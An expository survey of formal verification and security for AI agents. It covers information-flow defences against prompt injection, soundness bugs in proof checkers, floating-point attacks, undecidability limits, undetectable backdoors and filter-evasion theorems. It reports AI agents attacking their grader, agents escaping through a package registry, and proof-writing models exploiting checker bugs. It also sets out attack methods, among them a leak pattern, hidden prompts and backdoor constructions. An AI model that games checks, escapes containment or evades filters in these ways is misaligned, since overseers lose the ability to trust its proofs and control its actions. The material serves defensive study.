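Information-flow control closes some of these gaps without interpreting any text. The software labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, then uses the labels to decide which actions to allow.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Each value has an integrity label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in the model's input. FIDES can then require that only trusted data determine an action with consequences, and that information go only to people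 on its list of readers.

These rules would block most useful work if applied to an ordinary agent, because everything the model writes after reading a web page would be untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. For example, if a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to Ann, the main model fetches the emails without seeing their text. A second model, which has no access to tools, writes the summary into another variable, and the main model calls a tool to send that variable's contents to Ann. An injection in the emails can change the summary but not the recipient.

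Sometimes the main model has to know something about the untrusted text, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so the answer can't contain an injected instruction. An attacker can still change the answer and so affect whether the agent creates a calendar entry.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted data and can only return values to that program. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends this design to multi-agent systems, where an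 injection can pass from one agent to another.

A complete plan made before any tool runs also helps with policies that Schneider's monitor can't enforce. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every path through them. It can verify, for example, that whenever the agent opens a security ticket, it later resolves the ticket or passes it to a specialist team. The check caught all seven plans that broke such rules. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. A proof from the model checker shows that every path through the plan includes the required follow-up step, but the step could still fail when it runs. The researchers could check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance. Most of the others depend on facts known only during the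 run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, if an agent performs the same sequence of operations on two databases that differ only in their secret data, the public results must be identical. This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public message, but it doesn't cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of operations. For example, an agent that sends a harmless message only when a salary exceeds 100,000 euros can reveal whether the salary is above that amount.

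Noninterference is a stronger property that also covers such choices. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show how easily a system can miss them. They found that CaMeL could leak a secret through code of this form:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_mail(attacker, "rich")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it under a condition that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false, so CaMeL marks `tmp` as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays unmarked and CaMeL allows the email. When the balance is low, the program sends no email, so the attacker can tell whether the balance is high by whether an email arrives. The leak occurs only if the plan contains this pattern, but a sound system would block the leak whatever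 the plan contained.

Garby and colleagues built a language for writing agents, LLMbda, and proved that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, meaning that changing secret inputs doesn't change the probabilities of public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and it applies to the same interpreter that calls the model. Programs can mark untrusted data as trusted, which they call endorsement. This weakens the protection against injections but not the guarantee for secrets.

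### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Percentage of tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

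On average across the four groups of tasks, the unprotected agent completed 84% and FIDES completed 50%. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and reached 68% on the travel tasks. 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent, and none violated the policies once FIDES enforced them. But Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks target. A developer who doesn't know where attacks will come from has to either distrust more data, which blocks more tasks, or risk missing a source.

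In CaMeL's original evaluation, as Singh and Srinivasa report it, the drop in completed tasks was much smaller, from 84% of AgentDojo tasks without the defence to 77% with it. Later tests were less favourable. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, where it completed 66.7% without policy checks and 37.5% with them. The models and tasks differ, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop clearly depends on what users ask for. In many of the banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which these policies are meant to prevent.

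More precise rules can block fewer legitimate actions. The mail assistant could require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tested a system with separate rules for each argument, and the system stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate action. But the test supplied correct labels in advance, and a deployed system has to work them out.

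Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies, about the same as CaMeL without policy checks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In about two-thirds of the pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack was easy to resist because it needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call.

Both successful attacks were on the same task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, which the attacker had replaced with a false bill. Randori had endorsed the file's contents because it couldn't do the task otherwise. Without endorsement, it blocked the attack, but its completion rate, measured with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%. The labels can show that the payment details came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine.

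## What a proof takes for granted

Randori paid the false bill without violating its guarantee, so a valid proof is not enough by itself. Kang and Kim set out four conditions under which an accepted proof makes a deployed system safe:

1. The checker is sound, so it accepts only real proofs.
2. The theory in which the proof is written is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its opposite.
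3. The specification says what people meant by "safe".
4. The deployed system can do nothing that the analysed model can't do.

The proof depends on all four assumptions but doesn't establish any of them. The developer also has to check again for every deployment whether the model matches the system.

### The checker

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs for a computer to check. One part of it, the kernel, checks every finished proof. Bugs elsewhere in Lean usually do no harm, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof they produce. But if the kernel accepts a proof of the statement "False", its acceptance of a proof no longer shows that the proven statement is true, because every statement follows from "False".

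Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers closed at least five routes to such a proof. People had used AI models to help find four of them. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but it worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), a program in that position already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

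A more serious bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, someone published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The security site Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but according to the version 4.32.2 notes from Lean (2026), one proof can exploit that bug and an unrelated bug in another checker at the same time, as Ramana Kumar had demonstrated with Nanoda. A second checker therefore protects less well against an attacker than against accidents, because an attacker can look for a proof that both checkers wrongly accept.

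Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes, which he found with the company's internal models. The notes for version 4.34.0 from Lean (2026) describe them. One exploits the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test misses some equalities, so it might match a with b and b with c, yet fail to match a with c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that had matched, so it accepted a and c as equal if it had already made the other two comparisons, and its result depended on the order of comparisons. A crafted input used this to build a definition with inconsistent parts and derive False from it.

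Nanoda catches the two exploits that an OpenAI agent built from this bug, but it accepted the false proof based on another of Selsam's discoveries. His remaining method corrupted the kernel's memory by overflowing a 32-bit counter, which required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of this. In a comment that Openwall quotes, he wrote that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

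All three of Selsam's bugs need an input built to trigger them, so a mathematician who checks her own work is unlikely to trigger one. The risk is greater when a developer has an AI model write the proofs, because the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, and exploiting a bug may be easier than proving the property. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write their proofs about an agent framework, and they include the Dafny verifier and compiler in their trusted base.

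Bugs outside the kernel can matter too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was in a function that extracts pieces of text. According to Lean's notes, what the function did when it ran didn't match its mathematical model.

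Kang and Kim list three ways to address doubts about a proof checker: run the proof through an independent checker, prove the checker's kernel correct in another theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to read. An automatic grader is also a kind of checker, and they report that the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident attacked their grader before anything else.

Neural network verifiers make mistakes as well. In the regular track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for three of the seven tools: 55 for SobolBox, five for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and they may have missed some. The benchmark built from 3-SAT puzzles is an exception, because its designer chose puzzles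 with known answers to catch bugs in the verifiers.

The organisers then rescored the results, accepting any counterexample that came within a millionth of violating the property, because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. The number of errors rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and two for PyRAT. In all 433 additional errors, the verifier had claimed a proof. Some of those proofs may be right in exact arithmetic, since a near miss isn't a violation, but a property that holds by less than a millionth gives little assurance on real hardware. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either rule. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

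### The theory

A sound checker enforces the rules of a theory, and an inconsistent theory allows a proof of any statement. In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory in which the collection of all types was itself a type. Jean-Yves Girard showed that it was inconsistent, and later type theories avoid that inconsistency.

Kang and Kim show that a theory only needs to be consistent for its safety proofs to be correct. Suppose a theory T proves that program P is safe, although P is unsafe. Then some input makes P produce a violation after some number of steps. Running P on that input for that many steps confirms the violation, and T can express that run as a proof because it includes basic arithmetic. T therefore proves both that P has a violation and that it has none, so T is inconsistent.

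Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then someone has to trust that theory. Kang and Kim still think relying on T is worthwhile. Without a proof, each new program needs its own safety claim, which rests only on tests. The consistency of T is a single claim that all proofs in T depend on, and logicians have studied such claims for a century.

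Axioms that a user adds are a more practical danger, because the checker accepts them without proof and a single false one can make the theory inconsistent. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) addresses this by listing every added axiom. They all state standard properties of matrices, so a mathematician can review them quickly.

### The specification

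A proof checker can't verify that a specification matches what its author meant. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of AI-written mathematics, much of it with Lean proofs. Kang and Kim point out that Lean's acceptance shows only that the formal statement in a file is a theorem. People have to read the definitions to find out whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. The collection's catalogue of formal proofs lists its review status as unchecked.

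The easiest specification to satisfy is one that constrains nothing. Suppose the mail assistant keeps a log of its deliveries, and the property is that every email in the log went to an address the user had named:

∀d ∈ log: to(d) ∈ named

If the program never writes to the log, the statement is true no matter what the program sends. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, and a verifier will accept it immediately.

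Moon and Varshney ran into this problem in an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes. They let the model that writes the safety property see the framework's code, which their pipeline normally hides. A model that can see the code might just describe what the code already does, which would be true but useless.

Giving the model the code made little difference for an agent that reads files. The model added a few details from the code, but the property still constrained the agent. The other agent retrieved documents to answer questions, and the template for writing properties had no field for some of the data it used. Without the code, the model used one of the template's fields as a stand-in, so the property still applied to something. With the code, the model left that field empty because it didn't fit the data. The property covered every item in that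 field, so with no items it was vacuously true.

The pipeline had three tests to catch bad specifications. It checked that the text was valid Dafny, that verification failed when the pipeline reduced the invariant to almost nothing, and that verification failed when a model put a plausible mistake into the proof. The empty property passed all three because they test the invariant, and the property was a separate consequence of it. Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline should also check that the program can reach a state where the property constrains something. For the mail assistant, that means finding a run in which the log contains at least one email.

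A specification can also omit a harm. A commenter on Hacker News quotes an engineer who found two bugs in a program verified with Lean. One let an attacker put the program out of service, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the runtime, the supporting software that a compiled Lean program needs to run. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

### The match between model and system

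The bug in the runtime fits a pattern that researchers already knew from distributed systems, which run on several machines at once. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems by reading and testing the code. None was in the verified protocols. Most came from false assumptions about the interface between verified and unverified code.

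Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0, because 2^24 + 1 is rounded to 2^24. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions.

An attacker can exploit these differences. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, started from artificial pictures and searched for inputs that refute a verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents a stronger attack that finds violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

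Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the computer they run on. A simplified version shows the idea. Let c be the computed value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, let M be a very large number, and let the network's output be

f(x) + M·(1 − c).

In exact arithmetic c is 1, so the second term disappears and a verifier can prove whatever is true of f. On a computer using single precision, c is 0 and M overwhelms f(x). Other versions of the attack detect the order of the additions, which can differ between machines with the same precision. These attacks misled every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested.

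Verifying the network in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network doesn't use exact arithmetic. The property to prove is instead

∀x ∈ D ∀z ∈ r(x, E): z ≥ 0.

Here E describes the hardware and software, and r(x, E) is the set of all outputs the network could give for x in that environment. This is much harder to prove, because a computer can add up a long list of numbers in a vast number of orders. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that proves it for machines where the order varies from run to run.

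How much this matters depends on who supplied the weights. Murray tested certificates based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning label's lead over another label can shrink as the picture changes. If the lead is m, the certifier checks that

m > L·ε.

The lead can fall by at most L·ε within distance ε, so in exact arithmetic no picture that close gets a different label. Other researchers had formally verified this certifier, and it made no rounding errors of its own.

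Murray searched three ordinary networks and found no false certificate for any test image at the usual distances. False certificates existed for specially constructed inputs, but only at distances of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter.

Murray then assumed that an attacker controls the weights. The attack adds a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and makes the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating point they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates were false for a network that classifies clothing, and at least 370, or 7.9%, were false for one that classifies small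 photographs.

A developer who trained the network can probably accept the small gap between real and floating-point arithmetic, but someone who downloaded it can't. Murray offers both of them a certifier that also bounds how far rounding could move the outputs. It rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it rejects few valid ones except on the photographs. Its theory is machine-checked, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate, unverified Python implementation.

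For agents, the proof's model doesn't match the real system when an agent can act through a route the model leaves out. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and could let a program gain extra privileges. A flaw like that might let an agent bypass a verified interface even though the proof is correct.

The package registry through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 was another such route. Kang and Kim explain that a proof can't reveal such a gap because the model defines what counts as an input and what counts as an escape, and reasoning inside the model can't show that those definitions are wrong. Someone has to compare the model with the real system.

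### The dispute over modelling the world

This comparison is hardest when a safety claim concerns the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a way to make such claims provable, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a specification and a verifier with a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

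Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of machines more capable than people, because no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. People don't need to trust the AI that finds a proof or understand how it did so, because a much simpler program can check the proof.

The best argument for this approach is that a world model doesn't have to be accurate. It only has to allow everything that can really happen. If Real is the set of behaviours that can occur, Model the set that the world model allows, and Safe the set that meets the specification, then

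Real ⊆ Model and Model ⊆ Safe together imply Real ⊆ Safe.

A car travelling at speed v with a constant deceleration of b stops after v²/(2b) metres. At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after 40 metres. If the brakes always achieve at least that deceleration, a car at this speed that starts braking 40 metres before an obstacle will stop in time, and nobody has to predict how the tyres will grip on a particular day.

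Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can work for the threats people worry about most. Proofs need a complete set of formal rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like one. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to get. He concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

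A supporter can reply that a conservative model needs neither complete rules nor exact data, as the braking example shows. A developer can also monitor the assumptions while the system runs, for example by measuring how well the brakes work and slowing down when the road is icy. This reply is convincing for cars, where engineers know what limits the motion. On ice, b might be only 1 metre per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 200 metres. A car that always allows for that distance is slow but still useful.

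This argument is much less convincing for biology. Suppose the claim is that an AI system never designs a molecule that harms people. Nobody has a formal rule for which molecules are harmful, so a conservative model would have to treat almost any new molecule as dangerous, and only a system that designs nothing new could be proved safe. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can include everything that might happen and still allow a useful system to be proved safe. This is possible for some tasks, but there is little reason to expect it for every dangerous use of a general-purpose AI.

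AI models have recently made proofs easier to write and attacks on proof checkers more likely. Developers can repair a checker, as Lean's did within days of the false Collatz result, but writing proofs faster doesn't reveal how a molecule acts on the body. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no system can do the mathematically impossible, but a proof shows only that an outcome is impossible in its mathematical model of the world.

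### Listing and testing the assumptions

Anyone who relies on a proof should write down its assumptions and ask of each one whether an opponent could make it false. Assumptions that an opponent can reach need adversarial testing, even when the proof itself is beyond doubt. For the mail assistant, assuming that an AI model wrote the proof, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Can an opponent reach it? | What to do |
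|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only real proofs | Yes, through the proof that the model wrote | Check the proof again in a separate process with other checkers |
| The theory is consistent | Only by adding a false axiom | Print the list of axioms and review it |
| `named` contains only addresses the user wants to write to | Yes, through text that the user pastes | Try to plant an address |
| The assistant can't pass off its own output as the user's typing | Yes, through the code that separates the two | Attack that code |
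| All email goes through `deliver` | Yes, through other tools or flaws in the operating system | Have a red team look for other routes |
| The deployed program is the one that the developer analysed | Yes, if the opponent can tamper with updates | Compare digital fingerprints before each start |

The answers depend on the threat model. Someone who can only send the user a web page can't alter an update, but a dishonest supplier might. The list will be incomplete, because nobody can write down an assumption they haven't noticed. Testers should therefore attack the whole deployed system as well as each listed assumption, and add the missing assumption whenever they violate the property in a way the list doesn't cover.

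The developer should state the proof and the test results together. An honest claim for the mail assistant might read: "If `deliver` is the only way to send mail, every email goes to an address that the user has typed. Three testers with full access to the source code spent two weeks looking for another way and found none."

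## Claims that no available static check can settle

Four obstacles can prevent a proof, and they differ greatly in strength. Undecidability theorems need no unproved assumptions, but they only rule out a method that works for every program. Cryptographic hardness can defeat even an inspector who has a model's weights, provided that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A more basic obstacle is that nobody has a specification of truth, manipulation or harm that a program could check. Finally, a proof about published weights stops applying once someone retrains them.

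### Undecidability

The halting problem asks for a single program that can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that an equivalent problem has no solution. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose that A is a program that always answers the question correctly, and consider this program:

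```
program Contrary:
    if A(Contrary) = "stops": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

Contrary loops forever if A outputs "stops", and stops if A outputs anything else. A is wrong about Contrary either way, so no A that is always right can exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide the property for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's description, which are easy to check, such as whether the program has at most 100 states.

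A claim like "this program never leaves the sandbox" is about what happens during a run, so Rice's theorem doesn't quite apply. Kang and Kim get the same result directly from the halting problem. They take a program Q that breaks out of the sandbox and, for any program T, build a new program that simulates T and then runs Q if T stops. As long as the simulation itself does no harm and doesn't prevent Q from breaking out, the new program breaks out exactly when T stops. A method that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem.

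The theorems concern a method that has to work for every program, including programs written to defeat it, such as Contrary. They don't rule out a proof about one particular program, such as the payment loop with its 100-euro limit. Kang and Kim call it a misreading to conclude that nobody can prove an AI system safe. A verifier can also stay sound without deciding every case by answering "unknown".

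The developer also chooses which program to deploy. They can write code with a simple invariant, limit the number of steps an agent takes, and keep its list of actions short. Kang and Kim recommend designing any system that contains an agent so that its safety has a proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. The search for a proof can still fail. Some safe programs have no proof in a given theory, and there is no rule for when to give up, but the developer can change the program and try again.

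Neural networks are hard to verify because of the computation required, not because of undecidability. A ReLU network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so a program can in principle settle the properties that verifiers handle, but the problem is NP-complete.

### Attempts to extend these limits to AI safety

Two preprints from 2026 try to turn theorems of this kind into limits on what anyone can prove about AI. Gumbau Mezquita considers a general AI that rewrites itself. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version x of the system into its next version, Φ(x). The main theorem is that, under certain conditions on Φ, no program can decide for every x whether this statement is true:

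x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even someone who knows the current version is safe has no algorithm for telling whether the next one will be.

This doesn't follow, as an example in the preprint shows. There, "safe" means that the program gives an answer for every input, and Φ always produces a version that answers at most one input, the number 0. Every safe version is therefore followed by an unsafe one, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can correctly predict that the next one won't be. The theorem still holds in this example, but only because no program can decide whether an arbitrary version is safe.

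The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose the new version responds to every input by searching for an input on which the old version outputs 0, and stops when it finds one. Even if the old version answers every input, no program can decide in general whether the old version ever outputs 0, so none can decide in general whether the new version stops. Some self-modifying systems are therefore unpredictable in this way, but not all are.

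The argument assumes that a general AI may change itself in any way a program can compute. That assumption no longer holds if the developer installs a new version only when it comes with a proof of safety that a fixed checker accepts. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices and classes a system that has stopped changing as "narrow", so a language model with frozen weights would be narrow no matter how many tasks it can do. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that an exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. No program can certify safety for all possible finite hardware configurations, but a developer only needs a guarantee for the machines in use.

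Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, takes a different approach. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million random bits almost certainly have a complexity close to a million. Let x record an AI system's input, its output and a policy, and let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system and every sufficiently large n, the system can't prove any statement of the form

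P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such a statement for a very large n, a program could search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print its x. That program would be short, because writing down n takes only about log n bits. So x would have low complexity, which contradicts the statement.

Hasan's theorem limits proofs that a string is complex, a limit Gregory Chaitin had already established in 1974. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but the theorem doesn't prevent a verifier from proving that a string complies without also proving that it is complex. If the policy is that the last bit must be 0, a verifier can check the last bit of any string, however complex the rest is. The same is true of a minimum stopping distance, one of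 Hasan's examples, if the string contains the relevant measurements. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, but a fixed program that checked those proofs would be the kind of verifier that Hasan's conclusion rules out.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is valid but depends on strict definitions. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI only if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. No system can be all three. People who assume the system is safe can prove that a program much like Contrary always stops, but the system can never give that answer itself, and one such failure disqualifies it as an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice, could avoid the conflict.

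### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptography is a more serious obstacle when a model comes from a supplier the user doesn't trust. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets it use a secret key to get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the requested amount. The classifier is as accurate as the bank expects on ordinary applications.

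One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ is as hard as forging a signature, so the bank could run tests for years without finding the backdoor. But the backdoor is sure to stay hidden only if the bank can't look inside the classifier, because an inspector who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

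A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues study two simple types of model, one of which is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. They prove that telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. For one type, the problem is about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. They leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same kind of backdoor.

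Such backdoors would also limit robustness proofs. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker could then produce a classifier that no efficient program can distinguish from a robust one, although a small change to any input would flip its label. A sound verifier never certifies this classifier as robust. If the verifier is also fast, it must fail to certify nearly all the robust classifiers too, including those from honest developers, because otherwise its answers would distinguish them from the backdoored one.

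The bank could check the training instead of searching for the backdoor. The company would prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers supplied by the bank. This takes considerably more computation than the training itself and is much harder to apply if the bank also relies on the company to design the algorithm. Training the classifier a little further may not help, because signature backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, works if the bank knows how much the attacker can change an input. But an attacker who knows the noise level in advance can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

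Attackers who can only corrupt training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

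Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the attack did. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which an attacker will try to keep rare. The result concerns working out the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover tampering with the weights or the random numbers.

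### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers often add a prompt filter, which checks requests before they reach a language model, or an output filter, which checks replies before anyone sees them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that both kinds can fail, under different assumptions.

The theorem about prompt filters assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, which more processors can't speed up. A user can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't, so the filter can't tell these prompts from innocent ones.

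The assumption that the filter is much faster than the model usually holds in practice. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, mentions that Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models. A much larger filter would be slower and more expensive to run. A filter as powerful as the model would also raise the question of how to make sure the filter itself is safe.

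The proof uses an artificial model that recovers any puzzle hidden in its prompt, spends a long time solving it, and then carries out the request inside. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but doesn't show that any deployed model works this way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by applying it to every filter-based system.

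Ball and colleagues admit that the model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial at first have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that experts had considered an edge case. In 2016 someone used it to steal more than $60 million. The 2026 version has a better argument. An outside body that can't see a model's weights needs a filter that works for every model, and one counterexample shows that no fast filter does. This is a convincing reason for a regulator not to rely on one universal filter, but it is little evidence of how well a filter protects a particular model.

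The theorem about output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, because it relies on a measure of harm that neither can consult. Ball and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of judging harm with a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. But the proof constructs an artificial measure of harm together with an artificial model, so the theorem doesn't show that instructions for building a bomb would get past an output filter. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

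Both theorems assume a defender who works from outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to the weights. Reading the weights wouldn't help a fast filter recognise the disguised prompts, because the filter still couldn't open the puzzles in time. But an inspector could look for the part of the model that opens puzzles and remove it, making the disguise useless. The theorems neither rule this out nor show that it would work. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues planted through random numbers show that, at least for simple models, having the weights is sometimes not enough to find a backdoor.

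These limits don't apply to the mail assistant's monitor, which never has to recognise a harmful request.

### Properties that depend on meaning

Truthfulness, manipulation and harmlessness can't be computed from a model's output alone. For example, the sentence "The pharmacy is open now" may be true at noon and false at midnight. The text is the same both times, so no program given only the text can always be right. A program with a clock and the pharmacy's opening hours could check this sentence, but checking truthfulness in general would take a formal record of everything the model might talk about. Manipulation and harm can't be determined from the text alone either, because they depend partly on the reader.

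Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, try to define security for AI systems as precisely as cryptographers define it for encryption. They conclude that, for a general-purpose system, no algorithm can define what makes an answer correct or useful. In one of their examples, a user asks "what is my next meeting?" and the system replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Harmlessness is no easier to define, because human values "seem to be a moving target", as Shafi Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine.

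Villa and colleagues therefore assume that some condition φ already defines which results are helpful and harmless. They allow φ to consist of several parts,

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₖ,

where ∧ means "and". Different components of the system can then take care of different parts, and Villa and colleagues prove that this division is sound.

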